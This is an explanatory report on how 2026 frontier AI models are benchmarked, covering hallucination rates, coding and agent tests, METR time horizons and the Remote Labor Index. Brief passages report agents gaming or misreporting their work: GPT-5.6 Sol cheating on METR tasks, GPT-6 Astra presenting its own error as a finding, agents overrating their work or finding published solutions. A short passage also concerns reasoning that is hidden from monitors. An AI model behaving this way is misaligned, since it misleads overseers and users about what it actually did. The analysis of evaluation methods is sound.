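Models can still score higher on HLE, though nobody knows how much higher. Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9% in the same tests by Artificial Analysis, close behind Fable 5, whose score includes Opus 4.8's answers to questions that Fable 5 refused. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions, half testing knowledge and half reasoning. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 came first on it and GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rankings also differ from one written exam to another. The earlier GPT-6 Astra led on GPQA Diamond but came last on HLE among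 the models in OpenAI's own launch table.

A lower bound on a model's ability is enough for most buyers but not for a safety assessor. Anthropic had been using a set of tests to rule out one dangerous level of capability, but in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on them to rule it out. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher, and they said no. Their answer is much weaker evidence than a failed test, particularly for outsiders, who have to trust a developer's staff to judge their own product.

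### Knowing when one does not know

Most of these tests score a wrong answer the same as no answer, so guessing can't lower a model's score. But wrong guesses may do users a lot of harm, because a confident wrong answer looks just like a right one. AA-Omniscience is designed to measure this kind of guessing. It has 3,000 factual questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software, which models have to answer from memory, without tools.

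Its "hallucination rate" is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The formula excludes the questions the model got right, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. An example with two hypothetical models and 100 questions shows how this differs from the chance that an answer is wrong.

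| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 90 | 50 |
| Wrong | 8 | 10 |
| Not attempted | 2 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 8 of 10 = 80% | 10 of 50 = 20% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | 8 of 98 = 8% | 10 of 60 = 17% |

Model A is more accurate than Model B and gives fewer wrong answers, even though its hallucination rate is four times as high. The high rate means that A rarely declines to answer when it doesn't have the correct answer. If A's users asked harder questions, of which it could answer only half correctly, and its hallucination rate stayed the same, it would give wrong answers to 40 of every 100 questions.

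The leading models of autumn 2026 differ enormously on this measure.

| Model and effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | about 69% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 4% |

Artificial Analysis reported that Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68%, the highest of any model at the time, and a net score of 46, which is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. So of the 32 questions in 100 that the model didn't get right, it must have answered about 22 wrongly. The same calculation for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had a net score of 54, gives about 59 right answers and only 5 wrong ones.

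Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also more than four times as many wrong ones. On these figures, Gemini is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking for ideas to check might prefer Fable, while someone who acts on answers without checking them should prefer Gemini.

Developers can reduce a model's guessing without reducing its knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the guessing rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by four points. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is higher, at 59%, but the two Astra figures aren't strictly comparable because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the test in October.

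Developers also use the same name for figures that measure something else. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2% and a few hours later 2%, according to archived copies found by Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. A reader who compared OpenAI's 2% with Gemini 4 Argon's 4% would be comparing two different quantities.

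### Closed questions and open-ended work

High scores on these tests are good evidence that the best models have broader factual knowledge than any one person and can solve very hard problems when the problem is fully stated and has a single answer that a tester can check. Scale Labs says that high accuracy on HLE, its own exam, would show expert-level performance on closed-ended scientific questions but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research independently.

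Part of the reason is that exam questions come with information that researchers don't have. A FrontierMath problem has an answer that an expert has already found, and that answer is a number or formula a computer can produce in 30 seconds. A mathematician choosing what to work on has no such assurance, and may spend a year on a conjecture that turns out to be false. In most research the argument also matters more than the final number, but FrontierMath doesn't grade the argument.

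Ordinary office work also differs from an exam in that the instructions are often incomplete and the worker has to notice what is missing. GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect scores on GPQA Diamond and Tier 4, but in Epoch's pilot experiment it set the output limit too low and then reported the resulting failures as a finding. No exam question would have revealed that mistake, because its writer has already designed the experiment.

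## Tests scored by running the model's work

Testers can also give an agent a computer and a job, then run the result to see whether it works. The agent has to find the relevant files, choose its steps and recover from its mistakes, so these tests are closer to ordinary work than exam questions are. A program still does most of the marking, which makes the tests easy to repeat but limits what they can detect.

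### One task from start to score

The tester starts a container, a sealed-off virtual computer holding the files and programs the task needs, and gives the agent a written goal. The agent types commands, reads what comes back and edits files until it declares the job finished or runs out of time. A checking program then inspects the result, which might be a repaired program, a database, a circuit design or a mathematical proof. In Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents do by typing commands, the testers copy the finished files into a second container and run the checker there. Its developers say this prevents many kinds of cheating and lets them re-mark old work after they correct a checker.

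FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, applies the same procedure to open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Each project has maintainers, programmers who decide whether to merge a proposed change (a patch) into the official code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes one task from a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a single function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" and always sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. It then has to use that function everywhere the program prints a warning, while following the project's rules on formatting and testing.

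FrontierCode's grading software can apply several kinds of check to a patch:

- It runs its own tests on the changed program.
- It builds the project and runs the project's formatting checks.
- It runs the agent's tests on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't have tested the change.
- It checks that the agent left unrelated files alone.
- A language model reviews the code against criteria that the maintainer wrote.

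Claude Opus 4.8 consistently failed the warning task, although its code worked. When a warning had several lines, the model used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the others directly to standard error. The user sees the same text either way. But if a programmer later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each multi-line warning would go to the file and the rest would still appear on the screen.

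The maintainer had made this a "blocker", a fault serious enough to stop a merge, so the patch scored zero. The rule is

score = 0 if the patch fails any blocker; otherwise, weight of criteria met / total weight

Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting and reports the average at whichever setting did best.

### Working code and acceptable code

Opus 4.8 would have received full marks on many earlier coding benchmarks, because they check only whether the code works. SWE-bench Verified, for example, runs a project's tests on the model's bug fix. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, from March 2026, METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 AI-written patches. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers reject human patches that their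 projects had accepted. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure doesn't describe today's models. The agents also couldn't revise their patches in response to maintainers' comments, as a human contributor would.

Cognition tried to close this gap by having maintainers write the marking criteria. More than 20 of them, from 36 projects, spent over 40 hours on each task. They tested the criteria with deliberately bad code to find any that were too lax, then with valid but unusual solutions to find any that were too rigid. If an agent gives a function a different name from the one in the tests, a language model adjusts the tests to match. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, an earlier benchmark.

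Maintainers don't read each new patch, though, so a FrontierCode score is a prediction of what they would accept, based partly on a language model's assessment of the code. Cognition also keeps the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check the scoring.

In June 2026 the best model, Opus 4.8, scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks. Scores on the revised benchmark, version 2.0, aren't comparable with that one. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1. Under Cognition's rule, a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share of acceptable patches can't be lower than the score. Fable 5.2 therefore produces code that is mergeable by the maintainers' written standards on at least about half of these tasks.

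Some of the differences between scores may come from the instructions given to the model. When OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on the earlier version 1.1 of FrontierCode, it added a message telling the model to avoid needless test files and unrelated clean-up and to follow the project's conventions, all of which FrontierCode's criteria reward. OpenAI says the message resembles one in Codex, its coding product, and that it did not tune the wording for the test. Codex users should get a similar benefit, but programmers who call the model directly would have to write a similar message themselves.

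### Errors in the checks

A checker can accept a wrong solution because its tests are incomplete, or reject a right one because its tests require something that wasn't in the instructions. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 needed repairs. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some gave agents too little time or computing power, and some had tests that didn't match the instructions.

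Terminal-Bench 3.0 had harder tasks, and the best models solved about 34% of them. For version 4.0, the developers removed eight of the 74 tasks, including two that every current model solved every time and two whose solutions had become public. They also corrected 19 tasks and gave every task an eight-hour time limit. The strongest models rarely reach that limit.

These repairs seem to have changed the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were nearly tied on version 3.0, at 34.4% and 33.8%. On version 4.0, Sol scored 37.3% and Fable 5 scored 44.5%, according to OpenAI's launch table. OpenAI may have used a different set-up from Terminal-Bench's developers, so the repairs may not explain the whole gap. But neither model had changed, so Fable 5's higher score was not a sign of progress. GPT-6 Astra's score was lower on the newer version, at 57.9% on version 4.0 compared with 87.4% on version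 2.1.

Even a correct checker misses errors its author didn't think to test for. An agent that updates the right customer's record but damages another can still pass if the checker looks only at the first. Agents can also cheat, for instance by finding a published solution. Terminal-Bench gives agents internet access and simply tells them not to look for solutions, and reports that this was surprisingly effective.

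### Current results by field

Most of the scores below come from developers, mainly from Anthropic's November 2026 comparison. That comparison predates GPT-6.2 Astra, so several rows use GPT-6 Astra instead. The only independent figures are the Terminal-Bench 4.0 scores for Astra and Carbon, from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. The Agents' Last Exam scores are estimates based on the differences OpenAI announced.

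| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | OpenAI's Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (software) | 49.1% | 42.8% (GPT-6) | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software) | 69.9% | 65.5% (GPT-6) | 61.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (mixed technical work) | 67.6% | 64.1% (GPT-6.2) | 65.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial credit (computer use) | 89.3% | 79.5% (GPT-6) | 81.5% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 41.4% (GPT-6) | 53.9% |
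| Agents' Last Exam, partial credit (professional projects) | about 59% | about 64.5% (GPT-6.2) | no score |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific computing) | 74.6% | 68.1% (GPT-6) | 64.8% |
| RoboDojo (simulated robot) | 64.9% | 29.8% (GPT-6) | no score |

**Software.** These scores justify giving a frontier model a clearly specified programming job if someone reviews the code before merging it. They aren't enough to choose a model by. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored highest on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67.2%. That is level with Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5.2, and the gap between Fable and GPT-6.2 Astra is about two of the 66 tasks.

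**Computer use.** In OSWorld, agents use ordinary desktop programs by looking at the screen and controlling the mouse and keyboard. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its speed. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's later ones for version 2.1 cover only the tasks that work without internet access.

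OSWorld's partial credit makes the models look more dependable than they are. An agent that meets three of a task's four equally weighted requirements gets 75% under partial credit and nothing under strict scoring. Fable 5.2's score falls from 89% to 55% when only complete tasks count, as thezvi points out. The other 45% of its tasks ended with something missing or wrong, and must have earned about three quarters of the available credit on average. That is useful to someone who will check the work and finish it, but a company that left the model unattended would get faulty work on nearly half its jobs.

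**Business workflows.** AutomationBench tests agents on tasks in simulated versions of the online applications companies use. Artificial Analysis runs a variant that measures the share of objectives an agent completes without breaking the task's rules. Scores on the original benchmark have tripled since the summer, from 17.4% for Fable 5 to 53.9% for Carbon, but the best models are still far from running such workflows by themselves.

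**Professional projects.** According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI gave partial credit when it compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, and it left out nine of Fable's tasks. With partial credit, a model's score can be much higher than the share of assignments it completes. The older Fable 5 has a score of 48.7% in OpenAI's launch table, but the benchmark's own pass rate for it was 22.0%. If the ratio is similar for GPT-6.2 Astra, it fully completes about three assignments in ten. Its score is therefore better evidence that it can do much of a long project than that it can complete the whole project.

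**Scientific computing.** Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research workflows that specialists wrote, in fields from biology to engineering. An agent runs the analysis, and each workflow has its own tests to check the work. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.4%, and several models now score above 60%. That rise is much too large to be luck.

The order at the top is far less certain. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 64.6% at launch, but Anthropic's table gives it 68.1%. CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra improved on its predecessor by nine points. That would put it at about 73.6% or 77.1%, either just behind or just ahead of Fable 5.2, depending on which starting figure is right. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points that Vellum, a software company, gives for each model in an earlier comparison by Anthropic.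 The scores support using these models to carry out an analysis that a scientist has already specified, but not using them to choose the research question.

**Robots.** RoboDojo tests whether a model can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the score of GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says it also beat most systems built to control robots. But Anthropic ran the test itself and used the same harness for all the general-purpose models, and that harness may not have suited Astra. The result is good evidence that general models are learning to control movement, but weak evidence about how well they would control physical robots, which have to cope with slipping objects and worn parts that a simulation may leave out.

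**Cybersecurity.** OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra and both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety policy. Developers reported the following scores.

| Test | Scores |
|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon 88.2%, GPT-6 Astra 85.4% |
| ExploitGym | Gemini 4 Carbon 54.8%, GPT-6 Astra 42.4% |
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Mythos 5.2 76.3%, GPT-6 Cyber 61% |

Google ran Carbon without guardrails, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is the version of Fable 5.2 with lighter safeguards, and OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber can get from these models. The two companies' CyScenarioBench scores can't be used to rank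 their models, because they come from different tasks. GPT-6 Astra's 100% on ExploitBench should also be read with some caution, because the model scored 39.0% on a newer set that OpenAI built from flaws of the previous three months. That was still far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.5%.

### Why the leader changes from test to test

Training explains some of the differences. OpenAI trained Astra specifically for professional work, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on Agents' Last Exam. Anthropic presents Fable 5.2 as its model for the hardest technical work, and it leads on code and perhaps on science. But Google designed Carbon for software engineering and cybersecurity, and outside cybersecurity it comes first in the table only on the business workflows test.

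Scores also depend on spending and refusals. Fable 5.2 beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5 by about nine points on AutomationBench, and thezvi attributes this essentially to spending more per task. Carbon's FrontierCode score comes from its medium effort setting, while Fable's comes from "xhigh". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or exceeds its output limit.

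Each developer also chooses which tests to publish. According to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon promises 'significant leap' in AI coding and cybersecurity*, Google claimed when it launched Carbon in October that the model beat rivals including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in nearly every comparison, in categories from coding to computer use and science. Anthropic's table from the following month includes the same three models, but on the coding, computer-use, business and science tests listed above, Carbon beats both of those rivals only on AutomationBench. Both companies' figures could be accurate, since benchmarks with the same label can contain quite different tasks.

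When the top models score this closely, price may be a better way to choose between them. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost per task. A team whose work resembles those tasks would get almost the same results from Sol.

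## How long a task models can complete

Fable 5.2's score of 67.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 helps compare it with other models, but gives little idea of how large a task to give it. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's 50% time horizon is the length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method, and its chart of horizons growing from seconds to hours became perhaps the best-known picture of AI progress.

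### From timed tasks to a curve

Version 1.1 of the test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can check the result. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded. If two people take two hours and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours (the square root of 2 × 8), so one slow worker affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

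The testers then choose a harness using a small set of practice tasks, and run the agent six times on every task in the main set. Software and human reviewers look for runs where the agent cheated, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least a week or two.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

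P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 50%. Because the formula uses logarithms, each doubling of t multiplies the odds of failure by e^b, whether from one hour to two or from eight to sixteen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average b of roughly 0.6 on the original tasks, so each doubling raised the odds of failure by about 80%.

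METR also reports an 80% horizon, h80. The odds of success there are 4 to 1, which gives

b = ln 4 / (log2 h − log2 h80)

For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, h was about 17.4 hours and h80 about 3.1 hours. Those are 2.49 doublings apart, so b is 1.39 / 2.49, or 0.56. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours, which would make b about 0.65. Both values of b give nearly the same predictions.

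| Time a person needs | Predicted success if h80 is 3.1 hours | Predicted success if h80 is 4 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 98% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 65% | 68% |
| 40 hours | 34% | 31% |
| 160 hours | 14% | 11% |

The last two rows are much less reliable than the first two. Few of the tasks are that long, so those predictions come mainly from the shape of the curve.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar because the main problem with these models is reliability. The formula supports his objection. With b at 0.56, Mythos Preview's 95% horizon would be about 27 minutes and its 99% horizon just over three minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could badly distort the result. Both figures are therefore rough, but for unsupervised use, minutes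 are a better starting point than the 50% horizon of 17 hours.

### What a 17-hour horizon means

The horizon measures how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would keep revising it. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, since a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

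The people in the comparison are newcomers to the project. METR likens them to a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the code would often finish much sooner. Naam cites estimates that newcomers can take up to ten times as long. If a company's own engineer would finish a job in 17.4 hours but a newcomer would need ten times as long, the formula predicts that Mythos Preview would succeed about 14% of the time, not 50%.

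A model may complete some tasks at its 50% horizon every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the first version of the test. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed job may therefore help little, as with GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench.

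An eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could do every job with an eight-hour day. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across the full range of paid work.

### Where the tasks ran out

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
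| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026, to selected users | about 17 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

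The first five rows show the values METR gave when it introduced version 1.1. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so its current figures differ somewhat. The Opus 4.6 figures come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative.

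The intervals grew because the models failed too few tasks. To find the 50% point, testers need tasks that the model can do and harder ones that it can't. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, which left little evidence of where its limit was. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

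The intervals come from resampling the tasks and runs, so they don't account for errors in the human times. Those errors weaken the measured link between task length and success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. For the strongest models, this tends to push the 50% horizon up and the 80% horizon down. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that a correction might cut the 50% horizon by about 30% and raise the 80% horizon by about 20%, though the effect could plausibly range from no change to a 60% cut and a 50% rise. The central corrections would put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at about 12.2 hours and its 80% horizon at about 3.7 hours, and would lower its predicted success on a 40-hour task from 34% to 20%.

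The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR moved from the first version of its test to version 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. Most of the new estimates lay within the old intervals, but more because the intervals were wide than because the estimates were stable.

### The cost of timing people

Longer tasks would fix the range problem, but someone has to find out how long they take people to complete. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

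A rough calculation with invented prices shows why. Suppose a tester pays contractors $100 an hour and wants three successful attempts at a 40-hour task, but half of all attempts fail after the full 40 hours. Six attempts would cost $24,000, compared with $600 for a one-hour task. Thirty of the 40-hour tasks would cost $720,000 and take 7,200 hours of skilled work. The cost rises in proportion to task length, and the horizon has been doubling every few months.

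*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios* argues that human time, even when it can be measured, probably isn't enough to explain how hard a task is. It proposes recording several features of each task, including the combined cost of the human and AI work needed to complete it. For very long projects, this cost should be easier to measure than human time, because few people would now do them without AI, but it would change with AI prices.

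### The estimates of November 2026

On November 20, METR extended the range of its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

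The new figure of a working week, about 40 hours, is more than twice the figure for Mythos Preview, although the two come from different sets of tasks. It is far below some of the guesses made before there was a measurement. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) mentioned studies suggesting 17 weeks or more. The new figure is the best available for the models of late 2026, but it is approximate because it depends on estimated task lengths.

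The models did much worse on work that needs judgement. In one exercise they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The week-long horizon therefore applies to work whose result can be checked, and a researcher choosing what to study next can't infer much from it.

### Disputes over the curve and the people

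Critics have found cases where the curve fits badly. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, even though its 50% horizon was originally 59 minutes. The model failed every task lasting two to four hours, which lowered the whole curve. The key range has only 14 tasks, so a few unusual ones could easily have this effect.

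*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* reports no known strong theoretical reason for success to follow a logistic curve, but it cites an analysis by Alexander Barry in which the logistic predicted held-out results at least as well as the alternatives. Barry also found that different reasonable curves give substantially different horizons. So METR's use of the logistic is defensible, but its horizons were probably accurate only to within a factor of about two, even before the recent models.

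Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. Most of the contractors did attend one of the world's top 100 universities. If they work faster than ordinary engineers, every horizon is shorter than it would be if it were based on ordinary engineers' times. But if unfamiliar projects slowed them down, every horizon is too long. Either error could be large in hours, but it would affect comparisons between models less, because all models are measured on the same tasks against the same human times.

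*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues instead that the horizons are too short. The human times include only people who succeeded, but skilled people also fail, more often on long tasks. If four out of ten engineers finish a ten-hour task, a model that succeeds on 45% of its attempts has done better than the engineers but still falls short of the 50% threshold. When models are compared with the human success rate at each task length, their horizons are far longer. That version is better for judging whether AI matches people. A customer who needs the job done will care more about the original measure, because a failed job is no more useful when a human would have failed too.

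### Tidy tasks and real work

The objection that the tasks are too tidy is harder to answer, and METR largely accepts it. Witkin quotes the original paper's list of ways the tasks differ from real work: a program has to be able to score the result, no task involves cooperating or competing with anyone, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. METR found that agents did worse on the messier tasks in its collection, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

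OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. In March the figures were 23% and 13%. If each band is represented by its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours), the October results imply that the log-odds of success fall by about 0.46 each time task length doubles, and that the agents would complete half of tasks about 2.2 hours long.

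Naam uses these data to argue that charts like METR's are badly misleading about real work. He calculates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

Some of that gap probably arises because OpenAI's hours presumably describe its own researchers, who know the projects, while METR's describe newcomers. If the difference in speed really were tenfold, it would account for most of the gap at 50% success and leave a gap of three or four times at 80%. Tenfold is the top of the range, though, so messier work must explain a good part of what remains. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's hours as hours of a company's own work. But the OpenAI figures don't show that METR's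 measurements are wrong for the tasks METR used.

The success rate of OpenAI's agents varied more by kind of work than between the two lengths of task. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

Outside software, task length may hardly matter. A survey of tasks from US occupations found that AI success was nearly flat in task length, which corresponds to a b close to zero in METR's formula. A horizon is then almost meaningless, because a small change in success rates can change it enormously. A hypothetical model that succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks and 62% of eight-hour tasks would have a 50% horizon of about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work. If it succeeded on 61% of the eight-hour tasks instead, its horizon would be about 1,800 hours,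 less than one year. To avoid this problem when comparing different fields, METR leaves out any benchmark on which more than half the models have a b below 0.25, which means that doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than 28%.

Programming and office work may differ because errors build up differently. One bug early in a long program can make the final test fail, but a long report may take a person all day mainly because there is a lot to write, and one weak paragraph doesn't ruin it. Whatever the reason, an employer can't use a time horizon measured on software tasks to decide which office tasks are too long for AI.

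All these horizons also depend on letting the model write out its reasoning. Feedbagel's *METR Research Shows Frontier AI Task-Completion Capabilities Doubling Every Few Months* describes a study of horizons without that written chain of thought. A model that can write can store a partial result, return to it and correct it. Otherwise, it has to do the work in the network's internal calculations, where an overseer has no text to read. A horizon measured this way would be useful to someone who monitors models by reading their reasoning, because it indicates how hard a problem a model could work through unseen. A buyer needs the ordinary horizon, because the model they use will normally be free to reason in writing.

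## Work judged against professionals

Time horizons depend on tasks that a program can mark, which rules out most design, writing and research. To test models on that kind of work, evaluators collect real commissions, give the model the instructions and files that a professional had, and have people compare its work with what the professional delivered or with a written standard. Over the past year, results for leading models have ranged from matching industry experts to getting only 3% of assignments fully correct. Much of that range comes from how the testers define success.

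### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from 240 freelance projects. The team hired 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. A few dozen projects came from elsewhere, such as work the team found online and used with permission. Each project includes a written brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and the time and price the professional reported. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

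The agent gets the brief, the input files and a list of file formats that the graders can open. Trained graders and subject experts then compare its work with the professional's and choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work satisfies the brief less well or is much lower in quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. The agent's work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
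3. The second verdict applies, and the agent's work is also better overall.

The automation rate is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict. A nearly finished project gets no credit. The team first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. If that figure comes from the launch results, when almost every project failed, it is weaker evidence that the verdicts are reliable than it seems. Two graders who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of them. If they each accepted 41% at random, they would agree on only about half, so the same agreement on the newest models' work would be much stronger evidence.

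The team also kept only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It left out physical work such as local photography, work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a site's search ranking, and projects that require talking to someone. It also left out back-end programming, because graders can't easily inspect it on a web page. Excluding back-end programming probably lowers the models' scores, since they are good at programming, while excluding conversations with clients probably raises them.

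| Date | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | about 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The 16.1% for Fable 5 comes from Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety, which runs the benchmark with Scale AI, gives 15.8%, or 38 of the 240 projects, a difference of less than one project. The November scores come from Anthropic's results table for Fable 5.2.

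Better harnesses account for some of the rise since launch. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. Because agents tended to rate their own work too highly, it also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

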